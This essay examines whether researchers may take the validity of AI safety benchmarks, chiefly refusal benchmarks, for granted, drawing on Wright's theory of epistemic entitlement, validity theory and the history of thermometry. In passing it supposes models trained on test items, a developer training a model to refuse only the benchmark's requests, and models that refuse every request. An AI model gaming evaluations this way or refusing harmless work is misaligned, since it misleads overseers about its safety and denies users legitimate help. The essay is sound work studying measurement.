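# Whether researchers are entitled to assume that safety benchmarks measure what they claim

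## What a safety benchmark claims, and what it means to be entitled to an assumption

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Safety benchmarks concern behaviour that could do harm or prevent it, such as whether a model helps with a crime when asked, or whether it repeats common falsehoods. Developers publish the scores alongside new models. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. A developer whose model is placed in a high-risk class takes on considerably more obligations.

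A benchmark score is a count or an average. Treating it as information about safety means assuming that it tracks some property of the model, and researchers mostly don't test that assumption. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of one safety benchmark, notes that scores now shape procurement guidelines and pre-deployment evaluations, although researchers rarely audit what the scores measure. Whether it is acceptable to leave the assumption untested is partly a question about measurement, which psychologists have debated for about a century, and partly a question about what anyone may take for granted in an inquiry, which philosophers discuss as entitlement.

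### Scores and constructs

Suppose some researchers write 200 requests that a responsible assistant should refuse, such as one for instructions for making a nerve agent or one for a letter to trick a pensioner out of her savings. They put each request to a model once, and a grader marks each answer as a refusal or as help. The model refuses 180 times, so its score, the refusal rate, is 90 per cent.

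Researchers use the model's responses to those 200 requests to estimate how willing it is to refuse harmful requests in general, including ones that nobody has written yet. That willingness is a construct, a property that researchers want a score to measure but cannot observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which one can read a score as a measure of its construct. Salaudeen and colleagues contrast constructs with criteria, which are directly observable. Saying that the model refused 180 of the 200 requests reports a criterion, while saying that it is unwilling to help people do harm attributes a construct to it, which goes much further beyond what researchers observed and so needs more evidence. In Salaudeen and colleagues' example of a language model that answers medical questions, counting its harmful answers is a measurement, reading the count as a sign of how safe the model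 is in medicine is an evaluation, and declaring the model ready for patients is a further claim that may or may not have support.

Real refusal benchmarks resemble the invented one. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, collects their designers' statements of purpose. SORRY-Bench's designers set out to evaluate "safety refusal", and OR-Bench's set out to evaluate "over-refusal", the tendency to turn down harmless requests. Both are useful because a model that refuses everything scores 100 per cent on the 200 harmful requests, and the score alone doesn't distinguish it from a model that recognises harm and declines to take part in it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), another audit, checked for blanket refusal with XSTest, which mixes plainly harmful prompts with harmless ones that look similar, such as a question about how to kill a program on one's computer.

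### What has to be added to a measurement

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the general point in a short formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

F is a set of models, and M(F) is the set of measurements that a benchmark yields for them. I is the inference somebody wants to draw, and A is the set of additional assumptions that the inference needs. The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". The measurements and assumptions together imply the conclusion, but the measurements alone don't imply any substantive conclusion. In the example, M(F) is the 90 per cent figure and I is the statement that the model is very willing to refuse harmful requests. Counting the refusals more carefully makes M(F) more accurate but gives no further support to A.

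Some of what goes into A is ordinary statistics. Freiesleben and Zezulka write a benchmark score as an average error over the n test items:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ an item, yᵢ the correct response to it, and ℓ a penalty for the difference between the model's response and the correct one. On the refusal benchmark the correct response is always to refuse. If the penalty is 1 for helping and 0 for refusing, the average error is 20/200, or 0.10. The quantity of interest is the expected error R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average penalty over the whole population of items from which the 200 came. Moving from R̂(f) to R(f) is the generalisation inference. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together suffice for it:

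- The test data are independent of the model, so that, for example, nobody trained the model on them.
- The items are independent random draws from a single distribution.
- There are enough items for the average to come close to the expected value.

A benchmark needs enough items to keep sampling error small. With a refusal rate of 90 per cent, the usual 95 per cent margin for sampling error is about four percentage points either way for 200 items, compared with about 13 for 20 items.

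The condition of random sampling is harder to meet. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that it cannot be tested directly and that it limits the population to which the estimate applies. Researchers who make up harmful requests are not sampling the requests that people send to chatbots, so their figure of 90 per cent is at best an estimate for further requests of the kind they would write.

The conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and a researcher who cannot meet them may still be able to draw a weaker conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka illustrate this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Computer-vision researchers had competed on it for years, tuning their methods to the same test photographs, so in 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set using the original procedure. The models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on it, but their ranking stayed the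 same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better more strongly than claims about how often a model errs.

Even a perfect generalisation inference does not show that a benchmark measures its construct. If a model refuses every message containing one of fifty alarming words, its refusal rate could be stable, based on thousands of fresh and randomly drawn requests, and known to within half a percentage point, but it would still measure the model's sensitivity to those fifty words. Inferring performance on the broader task from benchmark performance takes what Freiesleben and Zezulka call a conceptualisation inference. This requires that the benchmark capture the essential aspects of the task, that its items represent the relevant kinds of case, and that its scoring rule reflect what counts as success. Inferring a latent property of a language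 model also requires a theory that specifies the construct and its relation to other constructs, and test items that represent the behaviour the theory ties to it.

Psychologists have names for the two ways this usually goes wrong. Construct underrepresentation means leaving out part of the construct, as when all 200 requests are in English and 150 of them are about chemistry. Construct irrelevance means letting something else affect the score, such as the fifty words. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that irrelevant factors are hard to detect because they can raise or lower a score. They also warn that decades of theorising about human cognition have shown that such conditions are easier to state than to meet.

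### Two accounts of validity

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what validity is. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, defend a deliberately simple view. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test results. A thermometer is valid in this sense because temperature exists and differences in it make the mercury stand higher or lower. The refusal benchmark would be valid if models have a willingness to refuse harmful requests, and if differences in that willingness make one model refuse 180 requests and another 120. On this definition, validity doesn't depend on evidence, so a test could be valid even if nobody had ever shown that it was, and it could be invalid despite many encouraging correlations.

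Kane (2013) argues in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that we validate a reader's interpretation or use of test scores by judging how plausible the resulting claims are. This means writing the interpretation out as an argument, with every inference and supporting assumption between the test responses and the conclusion, and then checking whether the argument is complete and coherent and its assumptions are believable. Results on the same 200 requests might support "this model refuses more than last year's model" but not "this model is safe around teenagers". Freiesleben and Zezulka, who follow Kane, compare the argument to a bridge in which each inference is a span, and one failing span can bring down the conclusion however sound the others are. When the evidence for an assumption is thin, the remedy is to narrow the claim and go through the argument again.

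Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two accounts as complementary, with Borsboom's supplying an ontology and Kane's an epistemology. That seems right for the present question, which involves both. The validity assumption is the proposition that a given benchmark's score tracks the property its designers say it measures. It is a statement about models and scores, true or false regardless of what anyone thinks, much as in Borsboom's account. Whether a researcher is entitled to accept it is a separate question. Kane wants the supporting assumptions stated so that people can judge their plausibility, but the evidence for any one of them will come from another study with assumptions of its own. The demand for evidence either stops somewhere or continues indefinitely, and if it stops, Kane's procedure leaves open what entitles a researcher to stop there.

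### Wright on entitlement

The philosopher Crispin Wright offers an answer to the general form of this question in his part of the symposium *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004). He was responding to sceptics, who may argue that someone who looks out of the window and concludes that it is snowing relies on not being in a vivid dream. Any test for dreaming could be part of the dream, the sceptic continues, so nobody can get evidence of being awake, and therefore nobody has a right to any conclusion that rests on looking. Wright is willing to grant that nobody can get this evidence, but points out that the last step also assumes that a right to accept a proposition always consists in evidence for it.

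Wright denies that premise by distinguishing two sorts of warrant. Earned warrant is a right to accept a proposition that comes from evidence or argument for it, such as a measurement or a proof. Entitlement is a right to trust a proposition without any evidence that it is true. A person can have an entitlement without knowing it, just as people have legal rights they have never heard of. Wright (2014), in *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*, calls this the "welfare state" aspect of entitlement. Tyler Burge, who introduced a notion of entitlement in 1993 according to Graham and Pedersen's *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement*, uses the word differently. His entitlement is a right to rely on capacities such as perception and memory in forming beliefs, whereas Wright's is a right to trust the propositions that have to be true for such capacities to be any use.

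Wright distinguishes trust from belief. He concedes for the sake of argument that belief must be based on evidence, so believing something without any would be irrational. But belief is only one way of accepting something. A cautious driver acts as if every other motorist were dangerously incompetent. A court presumes the prisoner innocent until the verdict, whatever its members privately think. Trust is also a form of acceptance, and Wright holds that it needs little or no evidence and is not irrational for lacking it.

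Trust is also stronger than merely acting on an assumption. Wright illustrates the difference with someone who has to measure a table when the accuracy of the only tape in the house is in doubt. They may reasonably use the tape anyway and treat the reading as a working figure, but they cannot reasonably believe the reading while keeping an open mind about the tape. Similarly, a researcher with no view on whether refusal rates on the 200 requests track anything can use them to decide what to look at next, but cannot rationally conclude from them that one model is more willing than another to refuse.

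An entitlement of this kind always belongs to what Wright calls a cognitive project, which is a question together with a procedure for answering it. Looking out of the window and consulting yesterday's forecast are two procedures for answering the question of what the weather is like. A proposition is a presupposition of a project if doubting it in advance would rationally commit one to doubting the significance or competence of the project. "In advance" means that the doubt has to bear on the procedure whatever the result. Someone already convinced that a model is dangerous may start to doubt a test once the model does well on it, but that does not make "the model is dangerous" a presupposition of the test. Wright makes this requirement explicit in the 2014 paper, where he changes the term to "authenticity-condition" because philosophers dispute whether people presuppose such things in ordinary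 life. His examples include the reliability of instruments.

Wright gives the example of counting the books on a shelf in your office and getting 26. You can trust the count only as far as you have grounds for thinking that you counted correctly, that your eyesight and memory were working, and that books were not popping in and out of existence while you counted. You have checked none of this. You could have your eyes tested, for example, but you would need your eyes to read the optician's report. If you appeal instead to how well your eyes have served you in the past, you rely on your memory of those occasions, and probably on checks that you never made at the time. Each check is a new project with its own presuppositions, so there is no principled place to stop unless the checks reach presuppositions that are safer than the ones they started from.

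If no procedure could have all its presuppositions checked beforehand, a responsible inquirer cannot have a duty to check them all, so Wright does not infer that nobody knows how many books are on the shelf. Wright compares inquiry to riding a bicycle, where the rider takes a risk on the steering and the road surface every time. A responsible inquirer must still attend to particular grounds for worry. Wright suggests that when there is a specific prior reason to doubt a presupposition, the conclusion is no better supported than that presupposition. A smear on your glasses would be such a reason. It is a defeater, a reason that removes the right to go on trusting an assumption by counting against either the assumption or the grounds for relying on it.

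Wright turns these ideas into a definition. A presupposition P of a cognitive project is an entitlement if it meets two numbered conditions, and the explanation that comes after them adds a requirement about the worth of the project:

- The no-contrary-evidence condition: we have "no sufficient reason to believe that P is untrue".
- The regress condition: an attempt to justify P would involve further presuppositions "of no more secure a prior standing", and so on without limit, so that anyone who accepted a duty to justify P would be committed to an infinite series of justifications, each one vindicating the presuppositions of the one before.
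- The value condition: the project is indispensable, or at least valuable enough that its failure would be no worse than the costs of not carrying it out, and its success would be better.

The regress condition rules out many nonsensical assumptions. Wright imagines someone who predicts the winners at Newmarket racecourse by rolling dice for each horse. This method presupposes that dice can pick winners. Nobody is entitled to that presupposition, and the deeper reason is that anyone can test it against the race results, which rest on firmer presuppositions. When an assumption can be checked in an independent and more secure way, the regress never starts, so there is no justification for trusting the assumption without evidence. Critics have raised several objections to the account, including the worry that taking an inquiry's basic assumptions on trust weakens every conclusion that depends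 on them.

### The validity assumption for a refusal benchmark

Wright discusses perception, memory and inference, with the odd tape measure or radio telescope, and does not discuss AI. Carrying the definition over to benchmarks is an extension of the account, and it begins by writing the assumption out. For the benchmark of 200 requests it is this:

The share of these 200 requests that a model refuses tracks how willing the model is to refuse harmful requests.

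The project consists of a question, how willing a given model is to refuse harmful requests, and a procedure for answering it, which is to give the model the 200 requests and count the refusals. A researcher who doubted the assumption beforehand would have to doubt that the count, whether 180 or 20, had any bearing on the question. The assumption is therefore a presupposition in Wright's sense. Whether it is also an entitlement depends on whether it meets the conditions for one.

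The no-contrary-evidence condition requires that there be no sufficient reason to think the score fails to track willingness to refuse. Such a reason might be that the model refuses harmless look-alikes as often as the harmful requests, that its training data contains the 200 requests with refusals attached, or that an auditor has found that the refusals do not reflect a single tendency. Wright sets no threshold for when a reason is "sufficient". The wording also does not require anyone to have looked for such reasons, so a benchmark that no one has examined seems to meet the condition by default.

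Whether the assumption meets the regress condition depends on how it could be checked. Experts could judge whether the model's answers would really help a criminal, but this presupposes that the experts can tell. Researchers could compare the benchmark with a second refusal benchmark, but that one has a validity assumption too. Records of real conversations would show how the model treats people who mean harm, provided that someone can identify those people and that the records are representative. The assumption meets the condition if the presuppositions behind every such check are no more secure than the assumption itself, and if the same is true of the checks on those checks. It fails if even one available check rests on something more secure, as the race results do in the case of the dice. The answer could therefore change if somebody invents a better check.

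The value condition requires comparing a misleading score with no score, and the result depends on who is using it. A graduate student comparing two training methods loses a few weeks if the refusal rate turns out to track alarming words, and may well be no worse off than if the test had never existed. A company that takes a score of 90 per cent as a reason to release a model could be worse off, because without the score it might have tested the model in some other way, or waited. Salaudeen and colleagues make a similar point about regulation, where classifying models by benchmarks that miss the actual risk can produce a false sense of security. For such users, the condition holds only if believing a wrong score would leave them no worse off than having no score.

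## The argument for taking a benchmark's validity for granted, and the objections to it

Suppose that nobody has found anything wrong with the benchmark of 200 harmful requests. No auditor has looked at it, no developer has admitted to training on it, and the models that do well on it have caused no scandals. Wright's definition then supplies an argument that a researcher may trust the benchmark anyway. It runs as follows:

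1. A researcher wants to know how willing a model is to refuse harmful requests, and plans to find out by giving it the 200 requests and counting the refusals.
2. The validity assumption is a presupposition of this project.
3. Nobody has sufficient reason to believe that the validity assumption is untrue.
4. Any attempt to justify it would rest on further assumptions that are no more secure, and any attempt to justify those would rest on others, without end.
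5. A misleading score would leave the researcher no worse off than having no score, and an accurate one would leave them better off.
6. People may trust a presupposition without evidence when the conditions in steps 3, 4 and 5 hold.
7. The researcher may therefore trust that the score tracks willingness to refuse, and may believe what the scores imply about particular models.

We are assuming here that step 3 is true, and step 5 depends on who is using the score. Most philosophical objections are to step 6, Wright's general principle. Step 4 is a claim about checks, so we can assess it by trying some.

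### One chain of checks

The grader, which on many benchmarks is another language model, marked 180 of the model's 200 answers as refusals. The first new assumption is that the grader can correctly tell refusals from help. This is more secure than the validity assumption because it concerns 200 answers that anyone can read, while the validity assumption also concerns requests that nobody has written yet.

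A researcher who doubts the grader can have people label fifty of the answers. This assumes that the people label them correctly, which for most answers is a safer assumption than trusting the grader, because it is hard to confuse a flat refusal with a working recipe. But a model may also refuse at first and then give half the method, or agree and then give instructions that would never work. A person's label for these mixed answers deserves about as much trust as the grader's.

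Labellers decide the mixed cases by following their instructions, so the next assumption is that the instructions classify these cases correctly. This assumption is at best as secure as the labels. Two labellers may agree on all fifty answers because both are following the same bad rule, so their agreement is not evidence that the rule is right.

Whoever wrote the instructions had some definition of harm in mind. They had to decide, for instance, whether a model helps a poisoner by repeating what is in standard chemistry textbooks. Reasonable people disagree about this, and collecting more answers from the model won't settle it. The definition is less certain than the labels people give to clear cases. The reasoning is also circular, because the validity assumption is itself about *harmful* requests.

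In his part of the Wright and Davies symposium, Wright allows such chains to end only by reaching presuppositions that are *all* safer than those of the original project. This is possible for the grader, because reading the plain answers rests on safer presuppositions than trusting a program to read them. Nobody is therefore entitled to trust an unchecked grader. The definition of harm offers no obvious way to reach safer presuppositions. A researcher can stop the chain by stipulating that "harmful" means whatever is on a certain list, but this makes the claim safer by narrowing it.

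Step 4 is therefore false of some parts of the validity assumption and perhaps true of others. Wright's classification of presuppositions helps to separate these parts. Some presuppositions concern whether the investigator's capacities are working, some whether the circumstances are suitable, and some whether the concepts used to frame the question are sound. He expects all of these to come up again at each new level of checking, so he thinks some of them will be entitlements. In the refusal benchmark, the grader corresponds to the investigator's capacities, the test conditions are the circumstances, and harm is one of the concepts.

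The whole chain could also hold even if the benchmark were invalid. The model that reacts only to fifty alarming words would pass each check, since it does refuse the 180 requests and they are harmful. To catch this, a researcher needs a criterion check, which compares scores with a more direct observation of the property. Whether such a check relies on safer assumptions depends on the property.

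### Acting on a score without trusting it

Wright has a weaker notion, strategic entitlement, for people who have to use something before they can settle whether it works. He imagines Robinson Crusoe starving, with nothing to eat but brightly coloured fruits that he doesn't recognise and has never seen a seabird eat. If the fruits are nutritious, eating them saves his life. If they aren't, he dies, as he would have anyway. Eating them is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it does better than the alternative in one case and no worse in the other. Wright says that Crusoe is strategically entitled to accept that the fruits are edible, because he has no sufficient reason to believe that they aren't and, for his purposes, acting as though he justifiably believed that they are is dominant. The entitlement lasts only as long as he needs food and has no other way of getting it.

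Crusoe may eat the fruit without any confidence that it will feed him. Similarly, a graduate student with one benchmark and a week left could use the refusal rate to choose which of two models to examine first. If the score tracks nothing, the choice is no worse than tossing a coin. But this doesn't entitle the student to believe that the model with the higher score is more likely to refuse. Wright also discusses an airport passenger who takes out free accident insurance. Taking it is a dominant strategy too, but the passenger doesn't accept that the plane will crash, because anyone who accepted that would refuse to board. For Wright, accepting a proposition requires acting on it in every situation, not only when it is convenient.

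In 2004 Wright concluded that reasoning like Crusoe's could not support trust, but ten years later he changed his mind. He returned to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's argument for induction, the practice of inferring general patterns from observed cases, and added trust itself to the table of options. If nature is uniform, people who trust induction get many true and useful beliefs. People who don't trust it either get few or hold many incoherently, because they distrust the method that produced them. If nature is haphazard, everyone gets few. Trust is therefore the dominant option. Nobody can just decide to trust something, but Wright replies that the table can still show whether the trust people already have is rational.

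The equivalent table for the refusal benchmark comes out differently:

| | The score tracks willingness to refuse | The score does not track it |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust the score** | Many true beliefs about which models refuse | Many false beliefs about which models refuse |
| **Withhold trust** | Few beliefs, or beliefs from another source | Few beliefs, or beliefs from another source |

Trusting the score is better than not trusting it if the benchmark is valid and worse if it isn't, so trust isn't the dominant strategy. Reichenbach's argument for induction, if it works, depends on no other method succeeding in a world where induction fails. But a researcher whose benchmark fails has other methods, such as reading transcripts or paying people to attack the model.

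### Whether usefulness is the right kind of reason

Jenkins (2007), in *Entitlement and rationality*, objects that Wright calls entitlement rational without saying whether he means practically or epistemically rational. To illustrate the difference, Jenkins notes that it can be sensible to adopt an attitude because somebody will give you chocolate for it, but the chocolate has no bearing on whether the attitude is correct. Wright's requirement that a project have little to lose and something to gain resembles Pascal's Wager, the argument that one ought to believe in God because belief demands little and may bring a great reward. A common response to the Wager is that it offers a motive for believing in God but no reason to think that God exists.

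Wright could reply that the rewards he has in mind are knowledge and true belief, not chocolate or heaven. Jenkins builds a theory that would support this reply, on which an attitude is epistemically rational if it has the best epistemic consequences overall. She then imagines a goddess who will make all your other inquiries go very well if you accept one falsehood that you have no other reason to accept. Accepting it would bring you a great deal of knowledge but would still be irrational. Similarly, you don't solve a crossword well by writing in a word you have no reason to think is right, even if the goddess has promised to help with the other clues. Jenkins concludes that trust in a proposition aims at its truth, and that benefits to your other inquiries are irrelevant.

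She credits Nikolaj Pedersen with a related worry, that trusting a presupposition may be the best way to get on with a project without being the best choice epistemically, because accepting a falsehood is itself an epistemic loss. In *Entitlement, value and rationality* (2009), Pedersen asks whether entitlement is an epistemic kind of warrant at all, given that no epistemic reasons seem to support it. He rejects the defences that trust is a dominant way to promote epistemic value and that it maximises expected utility, but he thinks a different defence is available.

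According to Jenkins, Wright replied in discussion that he wants to show how we can live with the fact that the foundations of inquiry lie beyond inquiry and "still regard ourselves as rational". This reply has some force for perception, since nobody can give up relying on their senses, but it has less for benchmarks, which researchers can choose not to rely on. In another of Jenkins's comparisons, a person who could only get a job by killing somebody isn't excused by that necessity, because they could have gone without the job. A researcher who can only conclude that a model is safe by trusting an unchecked benchmark can likewise go without the conclusion, and needing a figure for a paper isn't evidence that the figure measures anything. They can instead report that the model refused 180 of 200 requests.

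Wright also says that an investigator earns a warrant by investigating in a fully responsible manner. Jenkins objects that a person could always be more responsible by checking one more presupposition, so Wright has to say where they may stop. She doubts that they may stop just anywhere, and gives the example of a scientist who trusts complex and sensitive instruments for several years without testing them. Wright could answer that the scientist had safer checks available, so the regress condition was never met. On that answer, whether someone has investigated a benchmark responsibly depends on which checks they could have run, and a lab with money and expert staff can run more than a student can.

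### Astrology, and methods that nothing can test

If people may trust whatever their projects presuppose, an astrologer would seem entitled to trust that the stars shape people's characters. Wright replies, as he does about predicting horse races with dice, that anyone can compare horoscopes with the lives of the people they describe, and that this comparison rests on firmer ground than astrology does. If it didn't, he adds, we would have to admit to a stand-off and suspend judgement.

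Wright finds another case harder. Suppose someone claims to have a special intuition about other possible worlds that are cut off from ours in space and time. Nobody can check the intuition against those worlds, and any test of it would have to rely on the same intuition, so there is no evidence against its reports as long as they are consistent. The conditions for entitlement therefore appear to be met. Wright responds by limiting what the entitlement covers. Once people have a conception of a faculty's subject matter, they may be entitled to trust that the faculty is working properly in suitable circumstances, but this doesn't entitle them to any particular view of what that subject matter is. He considers whether a further kind of entitlement could cover such views, and leaves open what would then rule out an entitlement to believe in wood spirits, ectoplasm and gods.

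Without this limit, the argument for trusting benchmarks would give the most support to the worst ones, because a benchmark would meet the regress condition more easily the vaguer its construct was. Suppose a benchmark for "inner benevolence" counts how often a model writes "we" instead of "you". Nobody can show that the count misses inner benevolence, because nobody has another way of observing it. A test of whether a model can write working software is much easier to show wrong, because anyone can run the software.

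Given this limit, the designer of the benevolence test may at most trust that, if models have a trait of benevolence, the count measures it. The existence of the trait needs separate support, and the same is true for refusal benchmarks. If Borsboom and colleagues are right that a test is valid only if the attribute exists, then assuming a refusal benchmark is valid includes assuming that models have a general willingness to refuse harmful requests. Researchers aren't entitled to assume this, but they can investigate it by checking whether different kinds of refusal correlate.

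### Davies: a right not to ask

Step 6 gives researchers a right to trust the validity assumption, as though the score could support nothing without that right. In his reply to Wright, Martin Davies doubts that people generally need such a right. In an example he takes from Wright, Jones writes an X on what looks like a ballot paper. If their society holds election drills as often as others hold fire drills, a bystander who sees this has no reason to think that Jones has voted unless they also have some reason to think that the election is real. If there are no drills or rumours of drills, Davies finds it much less plausible that the bystander needs such a reason. They may not even have the concept of an election drill. He proposes what he calls negative entitlement, a right not to doubt a presupposition, or bother about it, unless there is some reason to. It doesn't require trust or any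 other attitude towards the presupposition.

On this view, a benchmark score supports the researcher's conclusion in the absence of doubt. A researcher who had never heard of models memorising test items would therefore not have to trust that the model being tested hadn't. But benchmark researchers do have reason for doubt, because everyone in the field has heard of models that saw the test items during training, and most have heard of models that refuse every request.

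Wright's later paper replies to views like Davies's but concedes that having a warrant may not require any thought about its presuppositions. Children, for example, gain knowledge by looking at things without ever considering whether their eyes work. But someone who claims to have a warrant must be ready to endorse its presuppositions. If you announce that a blue jay has landed on the bird feeder, and a friend asks whether you take yourself to be able to tell a blue jay from a robin, you can't say that you have no view and go on making the claim. Publishing a benchmark score under a title that includes the word "safety" is making a claim of this kind. Anyone who publishes one has to be ready to say that they take the benchmark to be valid, even if they add that they have no proof.

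Davies's proposal also has a problem, which he discusses in the last part of his paper. Suppose that looking at a red table is enough, in the absence of doubt, to justify believing that it is red. You could then infer that it isn't a white table under red lights and, because it looked red, that your colour vision worked on this occasion. By repeating this with other objects in the room, you could apparently collect evidence that your colour vision is excellent, using only your colour vision. The philosopher Stewart Cohen, who raised this problem, called it easy knowledge. A researcher could similarly note that model A scored 90 per cent, infer that it is very willing to refuse, conclude that the benchmark gave the right result for model A, and repeat this for fifty models until the benchmark had a perfect record.

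Wright can block this reasoning because, on his account, the table's appearance is evidence only for someone who already has a right to trust the lighting, so it can't give them a first reason to trust it. Davies says that settling a question starts with supposing that the answer may be no, and someone who supposes that the lights may be red can't rely on how the table looks. On both accounts, once somebody seriously asks whether a benchmark is valid, they can't settle the question with scores that depend on its validity.

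### Leaching

Even if the objections so far fail and the researcher's trust in the benchmark is rational, the researcher still has no evidence that the benchmark is valid. Wright worries that this lack of evidence will spread to everything that depends on the trust, which he calls leaching. The sharper version of the worry is that accepting the benchmark's validity is risky, that accepting any conclusion that depends on it is therefore risky too, and that nobody can know something that is risky to accept.

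Wright answered in 2004 that if the presupposition is true, the researcher may have perfectly good evidence for the conclusion and may know it. The risk remains for the further claim that they know it. So if the refusal benchmark is valid, a researcher could know from the score that a model is willing to refuse, while being merely entitled to say that they know.

This is not much comfort to anyone who has to decide how confident to be. Take a researcher who gives the validity assumption a probability of 0.7. If the benchmark is valid, the score makes it 0.95 probable that the model is safe in the relevant respect. If it isn't valid, the score is no guide, and the researcher falls back on a probability of 0.3. The figures are invented, but the calculation is the standard one:

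Pr(safe) = (0.7 × 0.95) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.665 + 0.09 = 0.755

The researcher who takes validity for granted reports 0.95. The difference of almost 0.2 comes entirely from the assumption, and testing the model on more requests does little to reduce it. A larger test that raised the 0.95 to 0.99 would raise the total only to 0.783, while a criterion check that raised the probability of validity from 0.7 to 0.9 would raise the total to 0.885.

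A researcher with no evidence about validity may object that they can't justify assigning it a probability of 0.7 or any other number. But without a single number, their conclusion about safety is even less precise. If they can only put the probability that the benchmark is valid between 0.3 and 0.9, the probability that the model is safe lies between 0.495 and 0.885.

Moretti and Wright (2022), in *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching*, concede that the worry is more serious in terms of probability than Wright's first answer allowed. They use a result that the philosopher Roger White proved in 2006. Let E be some evidence, P the conclusion drawn from it, and S a sceptical hypothesis that rules out P but guarantees E. As long as S has some probability and E was not certain beforehand,

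Pr(P | E) < Pr(not-S)

Your confidence in the conclusion (P) after seeing the evidence (E) must be lower than your confidence beforehand that the sceptical hypothesis (S) was false. Since S guarantees E, seeing E makes S more likely and not-S less likely. P is only one of the ways in which S could be false, so it can't be more probable than not-S.

The refusal benchmark fits this pattern. Let S be the hypothesis that a developer trained the model to refuse these particular requests, so that it refuses at least 180 of them but helps with most others. Let P be the hypothesis that the model tends to refuse harmful requests in general. Suppose the researcher starts with a probability of 0.2 for S, 0.5 for P, and 0.3 for the remaining possibilities. Suppose also that the model would refuse at least 180 requests with probability 0.9 if P is true, and with probability 0.1 if neither S nor P is true.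 If the model does refuse at least 180, the probability of P rises from 0.5 to about 0.66, which is still below the 0.8 that the researcher initially gave to not-S. The probability of S also rises, from 0.2 to about 0.29.

Moretti and Wright offer two solutions. One is that an entitlement is a right to treat the presupposition as certain, which gives it a probability of 1 and the sceptical hypothesis a probability of 0. The other is that it is a right to ignore the sceptical hypothesis, leaving it out of the calculation. Their example is a philosopher who has just lectured on Descartes and can't remember on which level of the car park she left her car. She may worry about her memory, but not about an evil demon tampering with it. Moretti and Wright find the right to ignore more promising, although they don't finally commit to it.

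Neither reply seems to apply to benchmarks. Moretti and Wright use "sceptical hypothesis" to mean one that a person's evidence could never rule out, however long they investigated. But a researcher can investigate whether a model has trained on the test items, for instance by writing new requests of the same kind and checking whether the model refuses them. Moretti and Wright also discuss a sense of "risky" in which an outcome is risky if it could happen without needing any special explanation. They find that the failure of a basic assumption, such as that the material world exists, isn't risky in this sense because it would need an enormous explanation. A benchmark's failure would need hardly any, since benchmarks fail for ordinary reasons such as a careless grader or a list of requests written in an afternoon. A researcher who treats such failures as impossible raises their confidence from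 0.755 to 0.95 without having learned anything.

### Earning the interpretation

Salaudeen and colleagues start from the opposite default, that researchers must justify an interpretation of a score before using it. A researcher may report the 180 refusals straight away, but needs evidence before treating them as a sign of anything more general.

Researchers who follow Wright can skip part of this work, though less than the seven-step argument suggests. They must investigate any specific reason for doubt and check whatever they can using evidence more secure than the assumption itself, including whether the grader is reliable and whether the model was trained on the test items. They also need some independent support for the claim that the construct exists, and must consider the consequences of a wrong score. If a defeater turns up, they must stop trusting the score. They may take only the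 remaining assumptions on trust, such as a definition of harm that seems reasonable and that nobody knows how to improve.

Wright's side fairly objects that no study could ever begin if researchers had to justify all its assumptions first. But Salaudeen and colleagues can ask for enough evidence to support the particular claim, without demanding an infinite series of studies, and let a researcher who lacks that evidence make a smaller claim. A researcher who stops trusting a benchmark can still report the count of answers, whereas a person who stops trusting their senses has no smaller claim to fall back on, which is much of the reason for wanting entitlements. Reporting the count also requires assumptions, such as that the software saved the right answers and that the researcher can read, but these are ordinary ones that both sides accept.

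The two approaches also differ over who has to act first. If researchers assume a benchmark is valid by default, critics have to find reasons to doubt it. If validity has to be shown first, the work falls to the designers before they publish, or to anyone who wants to rely on the scores before they do so. Audits of safety benchmarks are rare, so under a default of trust, a poor benchmark could remain accepted for years because nobody had the time or money to examine it.

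## Thermometers and gravitational-wave detectors: instruments with no better instrument to check them

Researchers who follow Wright have to check whatever they can against something more secure than the assumption itself. It is hard to say what that would be for a refusal benchmark, because researchers have not agreed on a better measure of a model's willingness to refuse harmful requests. Physicists have faced a similar problem. In the eighteenth century they had thermometers but no agreed temperature scale, and in the early 1970s they had gravitational-wave detectors but no gravitational wave that everyone accepted as real. They still found ways to test their instruments, although the tests settled less than a comparison with a better instrument would have.

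### Inferring temperature from expansion

The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang discusses the first case in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A thermometer shows the height of a column of liquid, and the user infers the temperature from the height. Chang calls the difficulty with this inference the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course notes on the book, divides the problem into four steps:

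1. We want to measure a quantity X, here temperature.
2. We can't observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, here the volume of the liquid.
3. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y), which gives a temperature for each volume.
4. We can't discover or test the form of f by experiment, because we would have to know the values of both Y and X, and X is what we are trying to find out.

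A thermometer's reading depends on the liquid inside it. Suppose you mark 0 on three thermometers in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, and divide the distance between the marks into equal parts. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol thermometer reads 44 and the water thermometer reads 26. At most one of these liquids expands evenly as the temperature rises, and you can't tell which from the readings.

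Even the two marks were hard to set. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) reports that the best thermometers of the 1770s differed by several degrees Fahrenheit in where they marked the boiling point of water. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2°C at normal pressure before it boiled explosively. Investigators eventually got a more reliable mark by putting the thermometer in the steam rather than the water, at a standard pressure.

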